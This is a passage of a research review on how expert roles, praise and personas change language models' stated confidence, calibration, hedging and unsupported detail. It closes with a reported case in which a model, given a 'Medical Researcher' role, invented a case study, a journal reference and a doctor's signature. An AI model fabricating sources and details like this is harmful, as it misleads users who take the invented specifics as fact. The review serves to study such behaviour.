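In a second experiment in the same paper, Xu and colleagues did measure confidence in a role, though not an expert one. They gave the models roles that combined race, gender and age group, such as a Hispanic woman aged 25 to 39. This time they began both prompts with "You are a", and in the second they asked how many questions "you can answer correctly". Apart from the role, the request was almost identical to the one without a role.

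Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet were underconfident in every demographic role, and GPT-4o was close to balanced. Accuracy again barely changed, so the differences between roles came mostly from the confidence estimates. Llama and Claude gave lower estimates when playing women than when playing men, and lower estimates when playing people aged 18 to 24 or over 55 than when playing people of ages in between. The paper is inconsistent on race. Its introduction describes the Asian role as more confident than the others, but its conclusion lists it among the roles that made most models underconfident.

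These results show that a first-person role can change stated confidence without changing accuracy. They also show why an expert role needs to be compared with no role. Suppose a model states 70% confidence with no role, 65% as an expert and 45% as a layman. Confidence is 20 points higher for the expert than for the layman, but adding the expert role still lowers it by five points. Such a drop is plausible because two of the three models were underconfident in every human role they were given.

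Two other studies gave the model roles closer to the expert one. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) began the prompt for an early ChatGPT model with either "You are a confident GPT" or "You are a cautious GPT". The stated confidences looked much the same under both roles, and the ECEs were 0.274 for the confident role and 0.281 for the cautious one. An expert role only implies confidence rather than naming it, so it might have affected that model even less. However, the comparison covers only one model and doesn't include a prompt without a role.

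*Evaluating Prompt Engineering Techniques for Accuracy and Confidence Elicitation in Medical LLMs* (Naderi, Atf and colleagues, 2025) tested an expert prompt, called "Expert Mimicry", on questions from Persian medical board exams. The study covered five models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, in 156 combinations of model, prompt style, confidence scale and temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is). Its main findings are that step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy but led to overconfidence, and that emotional prompts inflated confidence further. These findings don't single out expert prompts, which may hint that expert prompts had a smaller effect. The hint is weak because a summary of 156 combinations has to leave most of them out.

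### Praise, criticism and a toaster

The phrase "world-class expert" praises a model as well as giving it a role, so it helps to know what praise does by itself. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this as part of a broader study of 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. In eight of the ten tasks, the models chose from a fixed set of answers and rated their confidence from 0 to 10, and the researchers compared each rating with the probability the model gave to the option it chose.

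Stated confidence and token-probability confidence were only loosely related. Their average correlation across individual questions was 0.135, so one measure accounted for about 2% of the variation in the other. Averages for whole tasks and models were more strongly correlated, at 0.483, but the question-level figure matters more to a user deciding whether to trust a single answer.

The ratings were also poorly calibrated. The average ECE was 0.287 for instruction-tuned models and 0.191 for base models, which developers have not trained to follow instructions. Instruction-tuned models often reported higher confidence too. People give expert roles to these models, and a further rise in stated confidence would make many of them more overconfident than they already are.

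Zhang and colleagues tested praise on three models with seven or eight billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3.1-8B. Before the task, they inserted a short approving, critical or irrelevant text, with three versions of each. One approving text was "You are a genius. You are very reliable at solving this task." In one critical text, they told the model that it knew nothing about logic, reasoning, maths or grammar. One irrelevant text was a remark about discussing philosophy with a toaster. In a further condition, they asked the model to make its rating reflect its own token probabilities.

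| Text added to the prompt | Mean stated confidence (out of 10) | Change | Correlation with token-probability confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | – | 0.266 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | +0.18 | 0.146 |
| Irrelevant text | 8.65 | +0.23 | 0.178 |
| Approval | 8.81 | +0.38 | 0.130 |
| Request to match token probabilities | 8.40 | −0.03 | 0.223 |

Approval raised stated confidence the most, by the equivalent of 3.8 points on a 100-point scale. It also halved the correlation between stated confidence and the token probabilities the model gave its answers. Asking the model to match its token probabilities made no significant difference to either measure.

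However, irrelevant text raised confidence by 2.3 points, more than half as much as approval did. Only the remaining 1.5 points can be attributed to the praise itself, and the researchers did not test that difference because they compared each kind of text only with the original prompt. Criticism also raised confidence, which is hard to explain if the models were responding to what the words meant, since an insult taken at face value should have made them less sure of their answers. Much of the effect seems to come from putting any extra sentence before the task.

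For the model with 80% confidence and 70% accuracy, the full 3.8-point rise in confidence would increase the Brier score from 0.22 to 0.229, and a 1.5-point rise would increase it to 0.223. Either rise would make calibration worse, but by much less than the 8-point rise, which increased the score to 0.242.

These three models may be a poor guide to how a chatbot would respond. They appear to be base models, because their names match the base versions in the paper's list and the added text came before worked examples, which the paper describes as part of the prompts for base models. A base model treats "You are a genius" as the opening of a text to continue, whereas an instruction-tuned model has learned to treat it as a description of how to behave. Praise could therefore affect an instruction-tuned model's ratings more, or it could affect them less because they are already near the top of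 the scale.

### Conscientious and anxious models

Personality descriptions offer another comparison, because they ask a model to act like a certain kind of person without directly claiming that it knows more. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) wrote ten such descriptions for *Judging with Personality and Confidence*, one for a high level and one for a low level of each of the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The highly conscientious character keeps everything organised and always follows through, while the character low in conscientiousness goes with the flow and leaves tasks until the last minute.

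Five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, rated how relevant a passage was to a search query on a scale from 0 to 3. The researchers then showed each model its rating, repeated the personality description and asked for its confidence from 0 to 100. A rating counted as correct if it matched the human assessors' rating.

High conscientiousness made the models more confident when they were right, and on GPT-4o and both Llama models it did so more than any other personality. It did little to limit their confidence when they were wrong. Low conscientiousness lowered confidence in wrong answers relative to the default prompt in all 24 combinations of model, prompt and test collection, but it also lowered confidence in correct answers. High neuroticism, which described an anxious and self-doubting character, had a similar effect on every model except DeepSeek-V3.

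Chen and colleagues describe low conscientiousness as improving calibration overall, but their measure doesn't quite support that. It combines two quantities, one minus the average confidence in wrong answers and the average confidence in right ones, by taking their harmonic mean (an average that stays low if either number is low). If a model states the same confidence $c$ for every answer, the result is

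$$\frac{2(1-c)\,c}{(1-c)+c} = 2c(1-c)$$

This formula doesn't include accuracy, and it gives its highest score, 0.5, when the model always states 50% confidence. A model that is right 80% of the time and always states 80% is perfectly calibrated but scores only 0.32. If it always stated 50% instead, it would be underconfident by 30 points, yet its score would rise to 0.5. So if a model usually states high confidence, almost any personality that lowers that confidence will appear to improve its calibration.

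The experiment does show that describing a character to a model can raise or lower the confidence it states, usually, but not always, in the direction the description suggests. The high-extraversion description included an instruction to speak with "enthusiasm and confidence", and in people extraversion tends to go with overconfidence. Yet only Llama 3 70B clearly tended to be overconfident in that role. An instruction about tone evidently doesn't always affect the confidence number a model gives.

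The experiment can't show whether the conscientious character is a good stand-in for an expert, though both suggest care and reliability. Its simpler rating prompt began with "You are an expert in evaluating the relevance of text passages" under every personality, including the default, so any personality was added to an existing expert role. The step-by-step prompt had no such opening, but it differed from the simpler prompt in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the word "expert".

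### Models from 2026

No published study appears to have repeated the comparison between expert and layman roles on models released in 2026. Xu and colleagues tested three models released between February and May 2024. The newest models state very different levels of confidence without an assigned role, some so close to 100% that a role could not raise them much.

Some recent evidence suggests that stated confidence can depend more on the model than on the answer. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports a test in which six frontier models tried to identify the answer written by a 17-year-old. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to being right or higher when the model was wrong. Average confidence, however, differed widely and consistently between models. This was one narrow task, and in other tests, current models' stated confidence has helped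 distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But if each model has its own habitual level of confidence, an average across several models could hide the effect of a role that raises confidence in one and lowers it in another.

A useful repeat would ask each model the same questions with no role, with an expert role and with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, and would word the request for confidence identically each time. If a role's effect varied from question to question with a standard deviation of 10 points, the experiment would need about 350 questions per model to have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 1.5 points, the effect of praise that remained in the test by Zhang and colleagues. About a dozen questions would be enough to detect a shift of 8 points.

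## Does an expert role make probabilities less reliable?

To tell whether a role damages calibration, researchers must compare the same model's probabilities, with and without the role, against known outcomes. Few studies do this. In one test, emergency-care roles improved medical models' calibration on emergency cases and worsened it on routine ones, probably because the roles made the models favor one answer. In another, a forecasting role made predictions more extreme but hardly changed their Brier score. Neither result supports a general rule that expert roles make probabilities less reliable.

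### Emergency roles on emergency and routine cases

In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested five medical language models on triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Four were versions of HuatuoGPT-o1, and the fifth was Google's MedGemma-27B. For each patient, the model chose between staying at home, routine care and emergency care. The cases included 1,466 emergency department patients with a suspected stroke or mini-stroke, and 201 descriptions of mostly less urgent complaints.

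The role was a single sentence in the system message telling the model it was an emergency department physician or nurse. The rest of the prompt stayed the same. For comparison, the researchers ran the models with no role and as a "helpful assistant". They measured confidence using the token probabilities of the three answer letters, rescaled to add up to 1.

On the emergency cases, the medical roles raised accuracy by up to about 20 percentage points and lowered ECE by a similar amount. On the routine cases, they lowered accuracy by about 10 points and made calibration worse. The researchers tested the accuracy differences for statistical significance but describe no such test for ECE.

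The gain in calibration may only reflect the gain in accuracy. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence and its average confidence stays the same, each extra point of accuracy lowers its ECE by one point. A role could therefore improve calibration without making the model's confidence a better guide to which answers are wrong.

### A shift toward one answer

Abdullahi and colleagues also counted how often the models chose emergency care, whether or not it was the right answer. Medical roles raised that share by up to 21 points. Suppose a role switches a share $s$ of the answers from routine to emergency care, and a share $q$ of those patients really are emergencies. If routine care was right for the others, the switch corrects $sq$ of the answers and spoils $s(1-q)$, so the change in accuracy is

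$$sq - s(1-q) = s(2q-1)$$

If $s$ is 21 points, accuracy rises by 19 points when 95% of the switched patients are emergencies and falls by 10.5 points when only 25% are. These figures are close to the published results for the two groups. A role could produce both results just by making the model answer "emergency" more often, without helping it tell urgent cases from routine ones.

This explanation holds only if most of the suspected stroke patients had true emergencies. The paper doesn't report how many did, but its other figures imply a minimum across all cases. In the role of a cautious emergency physician, the largest HuatuoGPT model labelled 72% of cases as emergencies and made 0.14 errors of excessive urgency for each error of insufficient urgency. Even if the other 28% were all missed emergencies, false alarms would make up only about 4% of all cases (0.14 × 28%). At least 68% of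 cases were therefore real emergencies, and the share was presumably higher among the suspected strokes.

The match is suggestive but not conclusive, because the 21-point shift and the 20-point gain may come from different models. AUROC would be a better test, because it would not change if the role only raised every patient's "emergency" score by the same amount.

The 20-point figure also can't be typical if every case counts equally. Abdullahi and colleagues report that the opposing effects largely cancel, leaving a modest overall improvement. But the suspected strokes outnumber the other cases seven to one, so a 20-point gain on them and a 10-point loss on the rest would average out to a gain of about 16 points. Either the usual gain on suspected strokes was much smaller, or the researchers gave the two groups equal weight.

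These calibration results may not describe what a user would see. On routine cases, the medical roles made some smaller models about 20 points less likely to write the letter they had given the highest probability, so the ECE partly describes answers that the models didn't give. The ECE also can't stand in for the calibration of stated confidence, because Zhang and colleagues found that stated confidence is only loosely related to token probabilities. A future study could measure both kinds of calibration at once, because when Zhang and colleagues removed the request for a confidence rating, accuracy stayed the same, and none of their measures changed significantly for instruction-tuned models.

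Describing the physician as "bold" or "cautious" had no consistent effect either. Two of the models chose emergency care more often as the cautious physician than as the bold one, and two others chose it less often. Emergency care is usually the safer choice for the patient, so a model that followed the description should have chosen it more often as the cautious physician.

In a separate test, three clinicians compared answers to patients' questions about medical safety without knowing which role had produced each answer. When they were at least 50% confident in their preference, they chose the answer from a medical role 77.5% of the time. The clinicians were co-authors of the paper, and they judged the advice rather than the model's probabilities. Still, the result suggests that a medical role can make answers more appealing to experts, even if its effect on calibration is mixed.

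### Bolder forecasts with the same score

Forecasting is a more natural test of calibration because each answer is a probability that can be checked against later events. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave 100 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as politics, economics and the weather to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B. The outcomes became known in December 2024, after the models' training data ended.

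The control prompt contained only a request for a probability. The researchers compared it with 37 variations, one of which began, "You are a highly accurate superforecaster, known for making well-calibrated predictions." Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Unlike "world-class expert", this role description mentions calibration, so it might discourage overconfidence.

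The role made the forecasts more extreme. The average forecast was 45.3% both with and without it, but the average distance from 50% rose from 13.4 percentage points to 17.1. The models' average confidence in the outcome they favored therefore rose from 63.4% to 67.1%, counting a 30% forecast as 70% confidence that the event won't happen. This is more direct evidence than the expert and layman experiment provides, because the models gave their own probabilities while in the role.

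The Brier score, however, improved by just 0.001, which was far from statistically significant. Given the study's margin of error, the true change was probably between −0.012 and +0.010. That range rules out a loss as large as the 0.022 caused by the 8-point rise in the earlier worked example. Smaller effects remain possible and could still matter to a forecaster, because *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasters, puts the likely advantage over a busy prediction market at only 0.01 to 0.03.

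### What an unchanged Brier score can hide

An unchanged Brier score doesn't mean that calibration stayed the same, because the score also depends on discrimination. To separate the two, put forecasts with the same probability into groups. If group $k$ contains $n_k$ of the $N$ forecasts, all with probability $p_k$, and a share $o_k$ of its events happen, then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(o_k-\bar{o})^2}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

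where $\bar{o}$ is the share of all the events that happen. The calibration term is zero if events happen exactly as often as forecast. The discrimination term is larger when the forecasts sort events into groups with very different outcomes, and it lowers the score. The last term depends only on the events, so no prompt can change it. Forecasters usually call the first two terms reliability and resolution.

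Suppose a model forecasts 60% on half of its questions and 40% on the other half, and the events happen 65% and 35% of the time. Its Brier score is 0.23, and it stays 0.23 if an expert role moves the forecasts to 70% and 30%. The model goes from 5 points underconfident to 5 points overconfident, so the size of its calibration error doesn't change.

Alternatively, the role might help the model sort the questions better, so that events happen 70% of the time in one half and 30% in the other. If the model forecast 84% for the first half and 16% for the second, it would be overconfident by 14 points, a serious loss of calibration. The Brier score would again be about 0.23, because better discrimination would offset that loss.

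Schoenegger and colleagues don't report how often events happened at each level of forecast, so we can't calculate these terms for their models. But we can learn something from the spread of the forecasts by writing the Brier score another way:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{Var}(p) + \text{Var}(y) - 2\,\text{Cov}(p,y) + (\bar{p}-\bar{y})^2$$

Here $p$ is the forecast, $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and the bars mark averages. The role didn't change the average forecast or the events, so it could affect the score only through the variance of the forecasts and their covariance with the outcomes. The standard deviation of the forecasts rose from 18.5 points to 21.7, which by itself would add about 0.013 to the score. The gap between the average forecast for events that happened and the average for those that didn't must have grown by about 3 points to offset this.

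Much of that growth could come from stretching the forecasts. Their standard deviation rose by 17%, and moving every forecast 17% further from the average would also widen the gap by 17%. If between 30% and 50% of the events happened, a Brier score of around 0.22 implies that the gap was originally 11 to 14 points, so stretching would add about 2 points. The remaining point or so is too small to distinguish from chance. The role may therefore have made the forecasts more extreme without helping the models predict which events would happen.

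### How other instructions compare

Of the 37 variations, 34 moved forecasts further from 50% than the control did, so this effect was not specific to the superforecaster role. Even a warning against overconfidence moved forecasts very slightly further from 50%.

The most useful comparison is with a prompt that began "Take a deep breath" and then asked for a probability in almost the same words as the superforecaster prompt. It raised the average distance from 50% by 1.2 points, about a third of the 3.7-point rise with the superforecaster prompt. So an added sentence can have some effect here whatever it says, much as irrelevant text raised stated confidence in the experiment on praise. The other 2.5 points may come from the role itself, but the researchers didn't test the two prompts against each other.

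The table shows the results for some of the prompts. A negative change in the Brier score is an improvement.

| Prompt | Mean forecast | Mean distance from 50% (points) | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 45.3% | 13.4 | – |
| Warning about overconfidence | 45.8% | 13.7 | 0.000 |
| "Take a deep breath" | 44.7% | 14.6 | −0.005 |
| Frequency in 100 similar cases | 42.7% | 15.2 | −0.014 |
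| Base rate first | 42.8% | 15.9 | −0.011 |
| Superforecaster role | 45.3% | 17.1 | −0.001 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 43.5% | 17.2 | −0.011 |
| Propose five answers, then choose | 47.0% | 17.5 | +0.033 |
| Bayesian reasoning | 47.6% | 19.9 | +0.030 |

The two prompts about base rates, or how often similar events happen, had some of the best scores. One told the model to start from the historical frequency and adjust it for the case at hand. The other asked, "Out of 100 similar cases, in how many would the event occur?" Their gains were not significant in the main analysis, which allowed for differences between questions and models, but were significant in a simpler analysis, also planned in advance. Both prompts lowered the average forecast by about 2.5 points, which alone would improve the scores if fewer than about 44% of the events happened.

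The Bayesian prompt also began with general knowledge, but it told the model to update its probability after each new piece of information. It produced the most extreme forecasts and significantly worsened the score. By the same variance calculation, the score worsened because the forecasts spread out much more without noticeably better separating events that happened from events that didn't. Their standard deviation rose from 18.5 points to 25, but the gap between the average forecasts for the two groups changed by little more than a point.

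However, the distance a prompt moves forecasts from 50% doesn't by itself predict how well they score. Step-by-step reasoning and the prompt to propose five answers both moved forecasts about as far as the superforecaster role did. One scored slightly better than the control, though not significantly in the main analysis, and the other scored worst of all.

In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, and tried longer prompts on the same questions. One prompt described a superforecaster in detail, explained calibration and resolution, and recommended starting from base rates. It changed the Brier score by −0.002. Another, written by Anthropic's automatic prompt improver, opened with "You are an expert forecaster" and set out a nine-step analysis. It changed the score by +0.006. Neither difference was significant, and both prompts gave so much other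 advice that it's hard to tell what effect the role itself had.

Only one long prompt had a significant effect in the main analysis, and it worsened the score by 0.023. The prompt, which came from real superforecasters, told the model to estimate odds, think of related events, and revise the odds as if each event had happened. Advice from experts doesn't necessarily help a model, even when telling it to be an expert does no measurable harm.

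### Economic forecasts and trial reports

A much larger comparison in economics found no benefit from expert roles, though it measured the accuracy of point forecasts rather than probabilities. In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) had GPT-4o answer 50 rounds of the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, using 2,368 descriptions of people with economic expertise. They found no measurable difference in accuracy between these answers and 100 forecasts per round made without a role. By contrast, they note, Hansen and colleagues found that replacing detailed descriptions of forecasters with a generic one reduced accuracy in an American survey.

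The simulated economists also agreed with one another far more than real ones did. For inflation in the following year, the typical standard deviation was 0.04 percentage points among the simulated forecasts and 0.24 among the human ones, although the two panels were about equally accurate. In a typical round, at least half of the simulated economists gave exactly the same figure. Anyone who took their agreement as a measure of confidence would have been far too sure of the forecast. Thousands of expert roles all draw on one model's knowledge, so their forecasts are not independent.

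Jeon and Lee (2025), in *A Multi-faceted Analysis of Cognitive Abilities*, report that an expert role harmed calibration. They asked two 27-billion-parameter models, Gemma 3 and its medical variant MedGemma, to find the sentences in clinical trial papers that covered items on a standard reporting checklist. The prompts gave the model the role of an auditor, told it to reason step by step, or showed it worked examples. They report that overconfidence was greatest with the auditor role, and that this role nearly eliminated the correlation between confidence and performance.

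This is weak evidence because the study had no plain prompt as a baseline, and its figures for MedGemma contradict the claim that the auditor role caused the most overconfidence. The study scored "accuracy" by how closely the selected sentences matched the experts' choices, using a strict threshold that gave average scores of just 0.06 and 0.09 out of 1. With scores near zero, the gap between confidence and accuracy nearly equals confidence, so the most confident prompt should have the largest gap. MedGemma's average confidence was 75% as an auditor, 81% with step-by-step reasoning and 94% with worked examples. Gemma 3 was most confident as an auditor, at 91%, but step-by-step reasoning was only about a point lower.

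### Studies that always use a role

Many studies of calibration can't show the effect of a role because they give the model one in every condition. Naderi, Safavi-Naini and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology*, tested 48 models on 300 questions from a specialist self-assessment exam. They first tried different prompts on GPT-3.5, then used the most accurate combination for every model. That combination included telling the model to act as an expert.

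Average confidence ranged from about 80% to 96% and exceeded accuracy for every model. The researchers acknowledge that their expert prompt may have encouraged this overconfidence, but they had no results without it for comparison. Models are often overconfident on hard questions without any role, so the role may have contributed a lot or nothing. Choosing a prompt for accuracy alone would also leave any harm to calibration unnoticed.

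In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) likewise told all 12 models in the direct test that they were superforecasters. The only alternative prompt had the models write a scene in which two forecasters, Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock, discussed an event after it had supposedly happened. It stated that both men were never wrong. Most models forecast worse with this prompt, and o3's Brier score rose from 0.135 to 0.199. The claim of infallibility may have contributed, but so may the fictional setting or the switch from predicting an event to describing it afterward.

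Some prompts assign a role so bland that it is easy to overlook. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, measured confidence in different ways, but every prompt for doing so began by calling the model "a medical AI assistant". Other studies compare one kind of expert with another. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which used panels of simulated experts to estimate risks, replaced subject specialists with superforecasters. The estimates changed by an average of 3.0 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.1, and the direction depended on the model. Panels of human experts differed from one another by 16.6 points. The choice of expert therefore mattered little, but these results don't show whether a model with no role would have given different estimates.

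## Does an expert role change hedging, invented detail and admitted limits?

Most chatbot answers don't state a probability of being correct, so readers judge the model's confidence from the wording, how specific the details are, and whether the answer acknowledges limits. An expert role could change all three without changing any stated probability.

No published study appears to have counted hedges in the same model's answers with and without an expert role. The closest studies suggest that a role makes answers longer and more specialized, and may add caveats. The clearest change is in how models describe themselves. When researchers gave open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) a professional role and asked where their knowledge came from, most answers didn't mention that the speaker was an AI.

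### How researchers count hedges

The simplest way to measure hedging is to have a program count words from a list, often per 100 words. The list includes hedges such as "perhaps" and "might", which weaken a claim, and boosters such as "clearly" and "definitely", which strengthen it. The program in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) matches whole words, so "maybe" doesn't also count as "may", and it ignores a match that closely follows a negation, as in "not clearly". *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) counts "think" and "believe" as hedges only when the model is stating its own view, as in "I think this is wrong".

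Longer lists let a program catch more expressions, but they can include many more terms for uncertainty than for certainty. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) combined two earlier lists into 536 terms. Three reviewers judged that 386 of them expressed more uncertainty, about eight times the 46 that expressed more certainty. The other 104 did neither.

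Expert roles also tend to produce longer answers, which can contain more hedges but fewer per 100 words. For example, a 200-word answer with four hedges has 2 per 100 words. If a role stretches the answer to 300 words and adds one hedge, the rate falls to 1.7.

A given hedge also doesn't stand for a fixed level of confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by sampling more answers and checking how many contradicted it. They then used each hedge's average confidence on one set of questions to predict the model's confidence on others. For GPT-5, the average error was 11 points on questions from the same dataset and 26 points on questions from different ones. Comparing answers to the same questions with and without a role would avoid most of the extra error from changing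 datasets, but the role itself might change how much confidence "probably" reflects.

Phrases such as "I think" are an especially unreliable sign of how strongly an answer commits to a view. In *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, Liu and Ren (2026) asked eight models either what experts generally believe or what their own position was. The frequency of such phrases could vary greatly without a matching change in commitment. An expert role might likewise replace "studies suggest" with "in my experience" without changing the strength of the claim.

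Another approach is to have a second model rate how sure an answer sounds. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Tao and colleagues, 2026) does this on a scale from 0 to 1, which can separate "almost certain" from "very good chance". But its instructions give the maximum score to an answer that avoids the question. The refusals that a mismatched expert role caused in Gemini 2.5 Flash would therefore have counted as completely decisive.

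### When fewer hedges are a problem

Hedging less makes a model worse calibrated only if its accuracy hasn't risen to match. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and hedges on 30 of them. It gets 61 of its 70 unhedged answers right (87%) and nine of its 30 hedged answers (30%). A reader could reasonably trust the unhedged answers and check the others.

Suppose an expert role removes the hedges from 20 answers, six of which are right. The model then gives 90 plain answers and gets 67 of them right, so the accuracy of its plain answers falls from 87% to 74%. Keeping it at 87% would require 11 more right answers, and expert roles rarely raise accuracy by that much.

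The reliability of the plain answers also depends on which hedges the role removes. If it had removed hedges only from the nine hedged answers that were right, the plain answers would have become slightly more reliable, at 89%.

### How much models hedge without a role

Models may hedge so little that an expert role makes little difference. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, gave 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and LLaMA-2. They read the answers and listed 105 expressions of uncertainty and 76 of certainty. Only 5% of answers to an ordinary prompt contained any of these expressions, compared with 65% when the prompt asked for them.

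Across all the prompts that asked for reasoning or for expressions of certainty, 20% of answers expressed certainty and 14% expressed uncertainty. The models were right in only 53% of the answers that expressed certainty, but that was higher than the 32% for answers that expressed uncertainty, so the wording helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues traced the overconfidence partly to training on human feedback, because raters tended to mark down answers that expressed uncertainty. Readers in their experiments relied on plain answers, which expressed neither certainty nor uncertainty, about as often as on answers that expressed certainty.

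Those models are old, and multiple-choice questions tend to get short answers. Longer answers leave more room for hedging, though models still appear to hedge less than people. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people trying to persuade quiz-takers used hedges about 40% more often than models given the same task.

Prompts can change how much a model hedges. In *Demands Are All You Need* (2026), three small models answered 50 factual and 50 opinion questions. One of the three, GPT-4o mini, scored the hedging in all the answers from 0 to 4. With no added text, the average was 0.07 on factual questions and 1.59 on opinion questions. A prompt demanding a straight answer with "no maybes, no qualifiers" lowered these averages to 0 and 0.43. But this prompt asked for less hedging, which an expert role doesn't do. The factual questions were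 also as easy as "Who wrote Hamlet?", so the models had almost no hedges to remove. A useful test of expert roles would need questions hard enough to make hedging appropriate.

Describing a character to a model can also change how often it hedges. *MetaCLASS* (2026) simulated students who overrated or underrated their own ability, and the underconfident students hedged three to four times as often. But those descriptions were about confidence, while "world-class expert" describes knowledge, so a model given that role could either sound certain or qualify its claims as a careful specialist would.

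### Deeper answers that are harder to read

The limited evidence suggests that expert roles lead models to add more caveats. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 1,140 open-ended questions to GPT-4o mini under four conditions: no role, a generic role such as "You are an expert economist", and two in which software chose one of 38 prepared roles to suit the question. One of these two used the role whose text was most similar to the question, and in the other a model made the final choice from a shortlist. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities without being shown which prompt had produced them.

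| Prompt | Expert depth | Clarity | Accuracy | Safety | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 3.638 | 4.896 | 4.054 | 4.693 | 4.390 |
| Generic expert role | 3.823 | 4.716 | 4.052 | 4.626 | 4.373 |
| Role chosen by similarity | 3.896 | 4.514 | 3.986 | 4.780 | 4.349 |
| Role chosen by a model | 3.923 | 4.550 | 4.005 | 4.809 | 4.382 |

The generic role raised the judge model's depth score by 0.185 and lowered its clarity score by 0.180, so the average hardly changed. The answers seemed more expert, but their accuracy didn't change. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a judge model may give higher depth scores for technical vocabulary.

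They also write that answers given in a role often contained more caveats and hedging. This would be the opposite of the feared effect, but the claim is based on reading the answers, not on a count. It may not apply to the generic role, since safety scores rose by about 0.1 with the prepared roles and fell by 0.067 with the generic one. If the judge rewarded caution, only the prepared roles made the model more cautious. These differences are small, and the paper reports no significance test for them.

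The extra material helped slightly on requests for advice but not on requests for an explanation. On 850 requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain, answers averaged 4.403 with a role chosen by a model and 4.376 with no role. On 284 requests for an explanation, such as how interest rates affect inflation, they averaged 4.319 with a role and 4.435 without one.

### Unsupported detail

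Specific details can make an answer sound well founded even when the model has no basis for them. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected real conversations in which users gave a chatbot a role, such as cardiologist or data scientist, and a substantial task. They wrote one version of each request with the role and one without it. Eight models answered both versions, and a simulated user continued each conversation for up to five turns.

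A judge model, Qwen3.5-397B, then checked each answer against the same list of yes-or-no questions for both versions. The non-fabrication score falls when an answer contains citations, statistics, names or other specifics that nothing in the conversation supports. The judge didn't look anything up, so a real statistic that wasn't supported by the conversation could lower the score as much as an invented one. A separate program checked whether the models had followed exact instructions, such as using no commas or writing eight sentences.

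The table shows how each score changed when the model had a role, in percentage points.

| Model | Expert depth | Following exact instructions | Non-fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | +19.81 | −24.53 | −2.45 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +18.45 | −26.95 | −1.60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.54 | −29.29 | −1.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.22 | −16.97 | −0.95 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.02 | −30.14 | −0.84 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.27 | −28.93 | −0.67 |
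| Qwen3.5-35B | +19.61 | −27.06 | +0.05 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.70 | −20.06 | +0.91 |

Expert depth rose significantly in six of the eight models and did not change significantly in Claude or Llama. The non-fabrication score fell significantly in five models, showed no clear change in two, and rose significantly in GPT-5.4. These results are more mixed than Ji and colleagues suggest in their abstract, where they also write that roles increase "unsupported real-world specificity". Even the largest fall was small, from 4.63 to 4.51 on a scale of 1 to 5 in Qwen3.5-4B, which means that the model passed about 88% of the checks instead of 91%.

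The effect may be larger than these scores suggest. The main judge was also one of the models being tested. When four judges rescored 200 pairs of that model's answers, the main judge found a drop of only 0.02 on the five-point scale, while GPT-5.4 found a drop of 0.16 and Claude Opus 4.8 a drop of 0.20. When the main judge directly compared answers from six of the models on non-fabrication, it preferred the answer given in a role only 22% to 36% of the time. A single unsupported detail can decide a direct comparison but would barely affect an average score.

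Much of the effect comes from length. Answers given in a role were longer, and when Ji and colleagues adjusted for this in the Qwen models, the increase in fabrication disappeared. These models apparently added more unsupported details because the role led them to write more, not because it made a passage of a given length less reliable. Readers of the longer answers still receive those extra details.

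The invented details often lend authority to the answer. Among 321 failures by Qwen3.5-397B in a role, 33% involved statistics and 25% involved named people, organizations or other entities. In an extreme case, a user asked for a detailed medical case study with references to images. Without a role, the model refused, partly because the images didn't exist. As a "Medical Researcher", it made up a case study, and later in the conversation it also made up a journal reference and the signature of a doctor at a named medical center. Its depth score rose from 1 to 5, and its non-fabrication score fell from 5 to 2.6.

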